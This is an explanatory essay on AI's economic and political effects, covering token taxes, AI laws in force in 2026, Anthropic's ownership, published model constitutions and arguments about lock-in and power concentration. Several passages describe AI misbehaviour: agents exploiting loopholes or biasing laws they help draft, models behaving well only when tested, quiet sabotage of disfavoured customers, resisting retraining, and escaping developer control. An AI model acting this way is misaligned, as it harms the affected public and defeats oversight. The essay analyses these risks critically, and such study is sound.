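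Suppose the town now spends $1.5 million a year on the bookkeeping agent. A 10 per cent tax on the whole amount would raise $150,000, still less than the $180,000 a year that the council lost. If businesses make up two-thirds of the customers and pay no tax, it would raise $50,000. The money would go to the national government unless the law gave the town a share.

Irwin and colleagues prefer their token tax, which is a percentage of the price, to a tax on computing operations. If a company halves the computing it needs to produce 1,000 tokens, a tax on computing raises half as much, although the tokens replace just as much human work. But their tax has nearly the same weakness. If competition forces the company to pass its savings on to customers, the price and the tax both halve. A fixed charge per token would avoid this.

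To collect the tax, governments would rely on the cloud companies whose computers run the models. Irwin and colleagues describe three stages of audit:

1. The cloud company checks the number of tokens from its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If it can't confirm the number, it charges a standard amount based on average use of that kind of model. Norway has used a similar method to tax oil companies.
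3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model produced its output.

Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that the first two stages depend on solving technical problems that are still open, so a government that introduced the tax today would need the third, which is the most intrusive. An AI company could under-report by dividing the same text into fewer tokens, by hiding the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers, or by misstating which model it ran. Some companies, such as Google, both develop models and run them on their own cloud, so they would be auditing themselves.

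Customers can also avoid the tax by running a freely downloadable model on their own computers. This would matter most if legislators dropped the exemption for businesses. If running its own model costs a firm 5 per cent more than buying tokens, a 10 per cent tax is enough to make it switch. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. Many voters might find it excessive for governments to monitor private computers to collect a sales tax.

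An AI company couldn't avoid the tax by moving a data centre to a tax haven, because the tax depends on where its customers are. This is the proposal's main advantage over a higher corporation tax. The company could still move its headquarters and its best-paid staff to a friendlier country, and its home government could retaliate. When European countries introduced taxes on digital services, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A small country on its own probably couldn't resist such pressure, but Irwin and colleagues think a group of countries acting together could, as the EU did with its privacy law.

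A token tax collected by cloud companies would reach even Fagan's ownerless tax-preparation service. The service pays no income tax because nobody knows who gets the profit, but it still has to buy computing from somebody. It would escape the token tax only if it claimed to be a business and got the exemption.

Irwin and colleagues want governments to introduce the tax before they come to depend on revenue from AI and lose interest in their citizens. The tax could pay for the town's services, but it wouldn't restore people's bargaining power.

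### Why a job market has no circuit breaker

Stock exchanges can respond to a disruption much faster than any tax authority. In the Flash Crash of 2010, a five-second pause in trading of a single futures contract helped to end the fall. US regulators then introduced automatic pauses for individual shares. Exchanges calculate a share's average price over the previous five minutes and allow trades only within a band around it, typically 5 per cent either way for large companies. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes.

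Regulators also tightened an older market-wide rule. If the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes. It stops again at 13 per cent, and at 20 per cent the exchanges close for the day. These pauses give people time to find out what is happening and bring in buyers.

Trading halts have a mixed record. The 7 per cent rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the pandemic spread, and trading resumed each time. But on 24 August 2015, exchanges paused individual shares and funds nearly 1,300 times. The pauses made it harder to value funds that held the paused shares, and some funds sold for far less than their holdings were worth. In January 2016, Chinese regulators introduced a market-wide halt and suspended it within a week, after investors had rushed to sell before trading stopped. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues explain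 this in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024) with a theoretical model in which the prospect of a halt makes prices more volatile and the halt itself more likely.

Even an imperfect pause requires powers that exchanges have over trading but nobody has over a job market. Employment figures come out monthly, statisticians revise them later, and nobody can order every employer to stop replacing staff. A five-minute trading pause also costs investors very little, whereas a five-month ban on changes in employment would keep accountants in their jobs but stop unemployed people from starting new ones.

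A pause works best when prices have moved by mistake and will recover once buyers return. But the accountants' clients weren't making a mistake, and the agent would still be cheaper after any pause.

American employment law's closest equivalent to a trading halt is a requirement that employers give 60 days' notice of mass layoffs. It delays layoffs but doesn't prevent them, and it generally applies only to employers with at least 100 workers. The town's dozen accounting firms employed about 17 people each, so they could all have closed without notice. The rule also doesn't affect firms that stop hiring, and reduced hiring seems to explain most of the missing white-collar jobs in the United States.

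Legislatures have built-in delays, such as waiting periods between votes and the need for a second chamber to agree, which give members time to notice a bad bill. But if AI agents were flooding members with convincing letters from voters who didn't exist, there would be no single measure to trigger a pause, as a 7 per cent fall in a stock index can trigger a trading halt. A pause would also leave the legislature unable to respond while firms continued to replace people with AI.

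### The laws in December 2026

The main AI laws in Europe and the United States mostly require the developers of the largest models to assess dangers, publish information and report incidents. None of them works by taxing AI or pausing a market.

| Law | In force | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, with enforcement since 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
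| California, SB 53 | 1 January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | 1 January 2027 | Register, publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours, summarise risks every quarter | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Illinois, SB 315 | 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, pay for an independent audit every year | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

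The three state laws are very similar. Their heaviest duties apply to developers that earn more than $500 million a year and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For such a company, a first fine of $1 million is at most 0.2 per cent of revenue. In the EU, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million, or 3 per cent of its turnover.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has an equivalent to the Illinois audit. New York may go further in another area. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul is considering requiring emergency switches that could isolate or shut down an advanced model acting out of control. It is unclear how long these differences between states will last, because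 the Trump administration wants a federal law to replace the state laws.

The state laws hardly cover lawful disruption. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* explains that, for New York to count a risk as catastrophic, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also have given expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, escaped its developer's or user's control, or acted without human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something like murder or theft. An agent that lawfully replaced a million bookkeepers would not meet this definition.

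Even enormous economic losses may not count under these laws. Under California's law, a fall in the value of shares isn't damage to property, and New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026) has a section on the same subject, headed "Loss of equity". A model that wiped out the value of every listed accounting company would therefore not reach the $1 billion threshold through those losses. Firms that only use AI are mostly outside these laws too. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* notes that buying an ordinary AI application doesn't automatically make a business subject to the rules for developers.

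Illinois may even have made it harder for towns to protect themselves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that the state law overrides local regulation of AI. If the town whose accounting firms closed were in Illinois, its council probably couldn't regulate the bookkeeping agent directly, even though the state law doesn't address the agent's effect on the town.

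The EU's AI Act defines systemic risk to include a significant impact on the EU's market through negative effects on "society as a whole". Read broadly, that could cover mass unemployment or a whole industry's dependence on one company. In practice, regulators have concentrated on more dramatic dangers. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies the Act names four risks that developers must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The Act also has special rules for AI that selects job applicants or monitors employees, but replacing employees doesn't by itself bring software under those rules.

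*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that the problem lies in treating AI as a product. Product-safety law focuses on whether a particular use is dangerous, so it tends to miss how AI shifts power between companies, governments and the public. The paper proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth actor in society and designing checks and balances among all four. The criticism fits the EU law well, but the remedy seems less necessary. A government can limit a company's market share, tax its sales or require a licensed accountant's signature without treating the company's software as an actor. Calling the software an actor could also help the company blame it for mistakes, as Air Canada tried to do with its chatbot.

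### When AI helps to write the rules

Laws and taxes can restrain AI from outside only if people make and enforce them. In *Superintelligence and Law*, legal scholar Kolt (2026) expects AI agents to take over part of that work by helping to write, interpret and enforce law. Kolt also expects agents to be subjects of law in practice, because their actions will either comply with it or break it, and to use law by making contracts and perhaps going to court through people they hire.

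AI already helps write and apply laws. In 2023, councillors in a Brazilian city passed a law about water meters without knowing that ChatGPT had written it. Some American judges use AI to research cases and draft opinions. Kolt's clearest example of an AI helping to write its own rules comes from Anthropic, which lists several Claude models as co-authors of the "constitution" that guides Claude's behaviour.

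Kolt gives several reasons why this could weaken the law as a constraint. An AI with influence over financial rules could make them more lenient for itself or for other AIs. If legislators and judges rely on the same model, its biases will enter both statutes and judgments, and courts will be less likely to correct them. AI agents could also change rules faster than people can learn them. Kolt argues that rules changing this fast would be an exercise of arbitrary power rather than law in the proper sense.

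An AI agent could undermine the law without breaking it, by exploiting loopholes. Kolt quotes the security researcher Bruce Schneier, who imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data and telling it to make as much money as it legally can. Some of the loopholes it found might be too complicated for anyone to notice, and it might find others faster than a tax authority could close them.

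Punishment may not help, because an AI needn't fear fines or deletion as people fear prison, and people may be unable to switch off a system much more capable than they are. Kolt therefore draws on the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who observed that people in a healthy legal system mostly treat the law as a standard they ought to meet, not just as a threat to avoid. Developers could try to build AI that does the same, so that it would respect the purpose of a tax as well as its wording. But it would be hard to tell such an AI from one that obeys only while it thinks somebody is testing it. Even sincere obedience would be less reassuring if AI had helped write the law.

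Companies have always hired lawyers to find loopholes and lobbyists to draft bills, and law has survived. Kolt accepts the comparison between companies and AI but calls the law's record with powerful organisations mixed. Unlike an AI system, a company is also run by people who have to live under the laws it lobbies for and whom a court can send to prison.

How much outside rules still constrain AI will depend largely on what people do with the drafts it writes. Suppose a state legislature decides that a licensed accountant must sign every tax return, and its staff ask an AI model to write the bill. The same model runs the bookkeeping agent. The draft exempts "routine" returns, which sounds sensible but covers nine returns out of ten. This could happen without any intent on the model's part, since it may have copied the phrase from an older law. If the state still had enough experienced accountants,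 a legislator could find the problem by asking one to read the bill.

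## Who would hold the controls, and should present institutions be preserved?

If a legislature relies on one company's model to draft its bills, whoever directs that company gains some influence over the law. Better control of the model increases that influence, because a model that reliably obeys lets its owner do things that used to need many people's cooperation. Chin and colleagues cite the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that self-control is usually good but control over other people, as in slavery, is not.

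Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, thinks the debate about keeping AI under control has distracted people from the question of who would control the people who control the AI. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, he explores a "tail risk", an unlikely but extreme outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and democratic institutions collapse even though no AI escapes its owners' control.

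### How controllable AI could concentrate power

Carvalho starts with governments that badly want AI to succeed. Western governments fear falling behind China, and they need economic growth to pay for pensions and healthcare. He expects events to unfold roughly like this:

1. Governments exempt AI companies from rules that slow them down, such as those on land use, energy, copyright and privacy.
2. They also fund the leading companies, protect them from spies and limit the number of competitors. The companies and the security services gradually merge into what Carvalho calls the "AI complex".
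3. With cheaper finance and lighter rules than anyone else, the AI companies buy up energy suppliers, chip makers and businesses that use AI.
4. The firms that remain independent can't do without AI, so the AI companies can take much of their profit or refuse to serve them.

Economists call the danger in the last step the hold-up problem. Suppose a firm replaces a department that costs $1 million a year with an AI service that costs $200,000. After the staff leave, the AI company raises its price to $900,000. The firm pays because rebuilding the department would cost more, and the AI company gets $700,000 of the $800,000 that automation saved. The AI company can do this only if no rival offers a similar service for less.

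A company in that position could also put pressure on whole countries. Carvalho imagines American AI companies withdrawing their systems from a foreign economy, which would have the effect of a general strike. They could also quietly give a worse model to customers they disliked, and those customers would struggle to prove it.

Carvalho admits that cheap AI would weaken this part of the argument. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a capable model that anyone could download, and it had apparently cost far less to build than its American rivals. If AGI were also cheap, threatening to cut off a customer would have little effect, because the customer could run its own model. He expects that large companies might still form around uses of AI, just as Google and Amazon profited more from the internet than the firms that supplied its equipment. These companies would have considerable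 political influence but less power to coerce.

Carvalho's other argument holds even if AI companies compete fiercely. It resembles gradual disempowerment in that rulers who don't need people have less reason to look after them. He adds that the rich could stop trading with everyone else. Today, a family that owns a car factory pays workers, sells cars and owes tax on both. If it converts the factory to make robots that cook, clean and farm the family's land, there are no wages or sales to tax. A feudal lord couldn't withdraw like this, because he needed a steward, a blacksmith and a butcher.

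This second story looks remote for now, partly because of facts Carvalho himself reports. One Taiwanese company makes 92 per cent of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company can build. A family with a robot factory would still have to buy chips. The first story is easier to believe because every step in it benefits the people who take it.

Carvalho's remedies include choosing some legislators by lot and building national AI systems outside the United States. Above all, he wants competition authorities to limit how much economic control a company accumulates, even if its prices are low. That could conflict with safety. One reason he gives for governments to restrict competition is that rival companies may take greater risks to stay ahead. A government that broke up the leading developers would therefore have more companies to supervise, each under more pressure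 to move quickly.

### Who directs Anthropic?

Anthropic's stock-market filing of October 2026 shows who can direct one leading developer. Several of its five classes of shares separate votes from money, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains:

| Class | Holder | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general shareholder matters |
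| A | Mainly investors, including the public | The other 49.9% |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Limited matters only |
| N | Mainly business partners | None, unless the law requires it |

The trust currently chooses four of the seven directors, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The seven founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, so any four can outvote all other shareholders on general matters, including the election of the remaining three directors. The founders together own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, roughly a tenth of the company, by the figures in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*.

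Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* defends the company's trust of that name. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a legal form that lets directors weigh the public interest against profit. But the form doesn't make directors answer to anyone for how they weigh the two, and the trust is meant to fill that gap. The trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, but they can replace directors who refuse to dismiss him.

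This structure has advantages for safety. Investors can't force the company to release a model that its directors think is dangerous, and the company warns them in its filing that its decisions may hurt the share price. Power is also less concentrated than in a company that one person dominates. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts the structure with SpaceX's listing, which concentrated power in Elon Musk.

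However, a structure that protects the founders from investors also protects them from everyone else. The town that lost its accountants could buy Class A shares and vote, but it would lose whenever the founders disagreed with it. No class of shares represents customers or displaced workers as such. Anthropic can also skip some of the usual stock-exchange requirements because the trust controls the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that one of these is the requirement to have an independent nominating committee, and that Anthropic is using the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president and the chief executive's sister, on the committee.

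Formal control of the board may also matter less than it seems. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal. It owes $69.8 billion of that within 12 months, slightly more than a year's revenue at the rate of its latest quarter. It has $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments, so the directors could afford to hold back a profitable model for a while, but doing so for years would be much harder.

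These commitments also suggest that leading AI is still expensive to build, as Carvalho's first story requires. He expected AI companies to buy their suppliers, but when Anthropic listed, its suppliers Nvidia and TSMC joined Alphabet, Microsoft and others in a $26 billion private purchase of its shares.

### Rules written into the models

A developer can also try to limit misuse of its models, including its own misuse, by training them to refuse some orders. Anthropic does this partly through the constitution that guides Claude's behaviour. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) want Claude to refuse to help with an illegitimate seizure of power, as the soldiers and officials it might replace could have refused.

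To judge whether an attempt to gain power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether others can still challenge the result, and whether the people involved are acting openly. It should refuse to help with an illegitimate attempt, even if Anthropic asks. Anthropic also wants Claude to avoid damaging the structures through which people debate and govern themselves, though it says the aim isn't merely to preserve the status quo.

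Under these rules, Claude should refuse to help a general overthrow a parliament. It should be willing to do the town's bookkeeping, because offering a cheaper service is an ordinary and open way to win customers. Most of the steps in Carvalho's first story are just as lawful. A model that followed the constitution perfectly could therefore help prevent a coup but still contribute to a slow concentration of economic power.

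The rules also offer less protection against Anthropic's leaders than against a rogue employee. The constitution gives high priority to not undermining Anthropic's legitimate decisions to correct, retrain or shut down its models. Claude may decline to take part in something it considers wrong, but it shouldn't sabotage its own retraining. If the company properly decided to drop the rule about power, the next model might not object to anything. The alternative, a model that resisted its developer whenever it thought the developer was in the wrong, would be dangerous if the model's judgement were bad.

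OpenAI publishes a similar document, the Model Spec, which it reorganised on 29 October 2026 around five values, including human agency. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI added principles meant to strengthen people's ability to understand, choose and act, and explicit guidance on supporting human oversight and correction. For example, if a user who once asked for predictable working hours wants help comparing job offers, the model can take that preference into account, but it should state the assumption so that the user can correct it.

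This protects the agency of the person using the model. OpenAI writes the document and sets the outer limits, developers direct their products within those limits, and users direct the model within what is left. People who are affected by the model but don't use it have no place in this hierarchy. The blogger thezvi notes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that OpenAI has moved the principle about controlling side effects to a level that users can override. The move may change little in practice, because users could already do much the same. But the harm may fall on someone other than the user who overrides the principle, as when an agent in one business trial sent strangers invoices for work they had never ordered.

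### Who can change the rules, and who can check them?

The companies write these rules and can rewrite them. OpenAI's October revision came only ten weeks after the previous one. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, thezvi argues that making Anthropic's document hard to amend this early would be a mistake, since it is at best a second draft on some of the hardest questions people have ever faced. That is reasonable, but companies could also use easy amendment to weaken their rules.

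OpenAI has sometimes asked the public how its models should behave. For *Collective alignment* (2025), it surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world, found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and revised the Spec on some points where they disagreed. But the respondents had no power to require changes. Belshaw, in *Claude's Constitution and the trap of corporate AI ethics*, worries that good company documents could make matters worse by making it seem normal for private firms to set the terms of AI governance. Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues, in *When Constitutional AI Outpaces the Technology*, would have Anthropic tie its undefined ethical terms to human rights law, which would make it harder for the company to change what those terms mean.

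Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare them with what a model does. OpenAI concedes that its current models do not yet fully reflect the new Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, and Anthropic's *Claude’s new constitution* includes a similar warning about Claude.

An outsider could test a model for favouritism by sending it pairs of requests that differ in only one respect. For instance, a tester could request campaign plans for two candidates who are identical except that one wants stricter regulation of AI companies. If the model consistently wrote worse plans for that candidate, the tester would have evidence of the quiet sabotage that Carvalho describes. But this method works only on models the public can use, and a company that wanted help gaining power could use a private version. To rule that out, outside auditors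 would need access to the company's internal models and some record of how it trained them.

### Are present institutions worth preserving?

So far, the objection has been that the wrong people might use AI to change institutions. Whether present institutions should survive is a separate question.

Old institutions often do useful things that nobody planned, which is one reason to protect them. The town's accountants may have warned clients who were heading for bankruptcy, or audited the school's accounts for free. Nobody would count these services when comparing the accountants' fees with the price of an AI agent, and the town might notice them only after they stopped.

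Another reason is that people need time to adjust. In Britain, the share of men who worked in agriculture fell from 61 per cent in 1700 to 29 per cent in 1840, by figures Carvalho cites, and even that pace badly disrupted communities. The town's change was much faster, as it lost three-quarters of its accountants in three years. The historian Karl Polanyi, whom Carvalho quotes, argued that a society should slow a change that is too fast for it, if it can.

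The same history also counts against preserving institutions as they are. In 1760, most people in Britain could not vote, and slavery was legal in many countries. Universal suffrage and the welfare state came later, partly because the upheaval of industrialisation frightened those in power. If someone in 1760 had found a perfect way to protect existing institutions from new technology, it might have prevented both.

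Some institutions that work well can't continue unchanged in any case. According to research that Carvalho cites, America's public pensions cut poverty among the elderly from 30 to 13 per cent between 1967 and 2000. But the US Treasury estimates that the government's commitments over the next 75 years exceed the money set aside for them by $79.5 trillion, nearly all of it for pensions and healthcare for the elderly. Growth from AI might save these programmes, so a policy of avoiding all disruption might help to bankrupt them.

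People's ability to change their institutions and to reverse changes that go badly seems most worth protecting. The town could do without a dozen accounting firms if its council kept the power to raise money in some other way. Losing the council would be worse, even if the firms survived. By this standard, Carvalho's scenario is bad mainly because the people who lost out could never undo it, and much less because it would be new.

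### Might aligned AI decide better?

Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, questions whether people should keep making the big decisions. He describes people as selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks aligned AI could do better on every count. He suggests that insisting on human decisions might be like letting a ten-year-old decide, and that refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. He argues that handing it over might even increase people's effective control, because they would get more of what they want. To keep governments responsive, he suggests that everyone could have an AI that actively represented their political interests.

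Davidson's case depends on strong evidence that the AI is aligned. He judges decisions by whether they benefit people or match what people would have wanted. Someone who values self-government for its own sake might prefer to live with worse decisions.

Even judged by results, a good average can be misleading. Suppose the town council chooses well on 60 of the 100 questions it faces each year, and an AI adviser would choose well on 85. Following the adviser could still leave the town worse off. If three of the remaining 15 questions concern the fees of the company that built the adviser, and it always favours the company, those three could cost the town more than it gains from the 25 extra good choices. Such an adviser would not be aligned with the council, though the council might find that hard to tell from the adviser's record.

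The comparison with a ten-year-old also leaves out some safeguards. Children grow up and take over their own affairs, and a court can remove them from abusive parents. People who handed their decisions to AI would need something similar, such as a yearly right to take those decisions back.

That right would be of little use if nobody could still exercise it well. Carvalho describes how Google DeepMind's coding program went from matching the median competitor to beating 85 per cent of them. If that discouraged students from learning to code, he argues, the same program might beat 95 per cent of the next generation even if it had not improved. A council that stopped making decisions could lose its skill in the same way, and the case for leaving everything to the adviser would grow stronger each year.

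Davidson's argument is therefore most convincing for decisions that people can later check and reverse, and weakest for decisions about who controls the AI.

### How AGI could make an institution last

Institutions have always changed in the end, often because the people who ran them died or changed their minds. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2022) that AGI could change this by making it technically possible to build an institution that faithfully pursues almost any chosen goal for millions, perhaps trillions, of years.

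Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals exactly. Computers can do this by keeping several copies and correcting any that differ from the majority. If each of three copies has a one-in-a-million chance of an error in a given place between checks, the chance that two have an error there is about three in a trillion.

A perfectly preserved text can still be ambiguous, as arguments about old constitutions show. Finnveden and colleagues therefore suggest preserving whole minds, either AI systems or digital copies of human brains. When a new situation arose, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original mind, explain the facts and ask what to do. The copy's values would not have drifted, because it would have had no experience since the founding. The institution could also brief several copies in different ways and let them discuss the answer.

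They discuss the usual reasons why institutions have fallen or changed, and how AGI might deal with each:

| Past cause of change | What an AGI-based institution could do |
|---|---|
| Leaders grow old and die | Rely on AI systems that don't age |
| New technology or ideas change people's values | Limit research and reasoning that might cause such changes |
| Officials or soldiers rebel | Replace them with AI systems whose loyalty it has tested |
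| Foreign powers intervene | Become so dominant that no rival can threaten it |

All this requires developers to have solved alignment, which Finnveden and colleagues say nobody has done. It also requires a way to correct AI systems whose goals shift as they learn, and an institution with uncontested military and economic power. They think a large majority of the world's powers could create such an institution by agreement. It would have to watch everyone else closely enough to stop them from building terrible weapons or a rival institution.

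They don't predict that anyone will do this or claim that it would be possible as soon as AGI arrived. But they suspect that extreme stability might take much less effort than their example suggests. Values might settle by default once people stopped dying of old age, technology stopped advancing, and AI could pursue any goal equally well.

The better people become at controlling AI, the more feasible such permanence becomes. An AI that reliably does what its founders want could permanently protect a democracy from coups or keep a dictatorship in power. Majority votes among copies would also not correct a mistake that all the copies share. If the founders had written a bad rule, the system would preserve that rule too.

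### Criteria for judging a transition

People who disagree about politics will also disagree about which institutions to keep. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) try to avoid that dispute by asking how the prospect of superintelligence should change a person's priorities, whatever they are. They call this a "vector field" approach, because it gives a direction of change for each starting point. Suppose one voter would devote 5 per cent of public spending to reducing inequality and another would devote 20 per cent. If superintelligence were a reason to add ten percentage points to either figure, they would favour 15 and 30 per cent. Both could support an increase, though they would still disagree about the right level.

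Bostrom and colleagues group their criteria under four headings:

| Heading | What a good transition would do |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | Realise the benefits soon, invest in safety, prevent failures of global coordination and limit turbulence |
| Allocation | Give everyone a share and avoid upending the current social contract |
| Population | Prevent the mistreatment of digital minds and manage growth in their numbers |
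| Process | Make decisions that are well informed, fast and adaptable |

The allocation criteria come closest to a case for preserving institutions. Bostrom and colleagues value some continuity, so that power doesn't become much more concentrated, or change hands much more drastically, than people could expect under present arrangements. Carvalho's AI complex would fail that test, and so would a lawful, orderly transition that left a few companies with most of the economy.

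Other criteria favour change. If superintelligence could cure ageing, people who might have been saved would die during each year of delay. Those who care most about people alive today therefore have a reason to hurry, but also a reason for caution, because the same technology might kill everyone.

The sharpest conflict is between preventing disasters and preventing the concentration of power. Bostrom and colleagues worry that superintelligence could make it cheap to build a weapon capable of destroying humanity. One response they consider is to favour a path that gives a single actor a decisive advantage, which it could use to stabilise the world if necessary. But this would also give that actor much of what it needed to make its rule permanent. Better agreements between governments would avoid that danger, but they might come too slowly.

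The criteria don't settle how to trade one danger against the other, but they do suggest making some rules harder to change than others. Almost everyone would want a ban on world-destroying weapons to last, so there is a good case for making it very hard to repeal. There is no such case for a town's tax code or an AI company's ownership structure, because nobody yet knows which taxes or owners will suit an economy with superintelligence.
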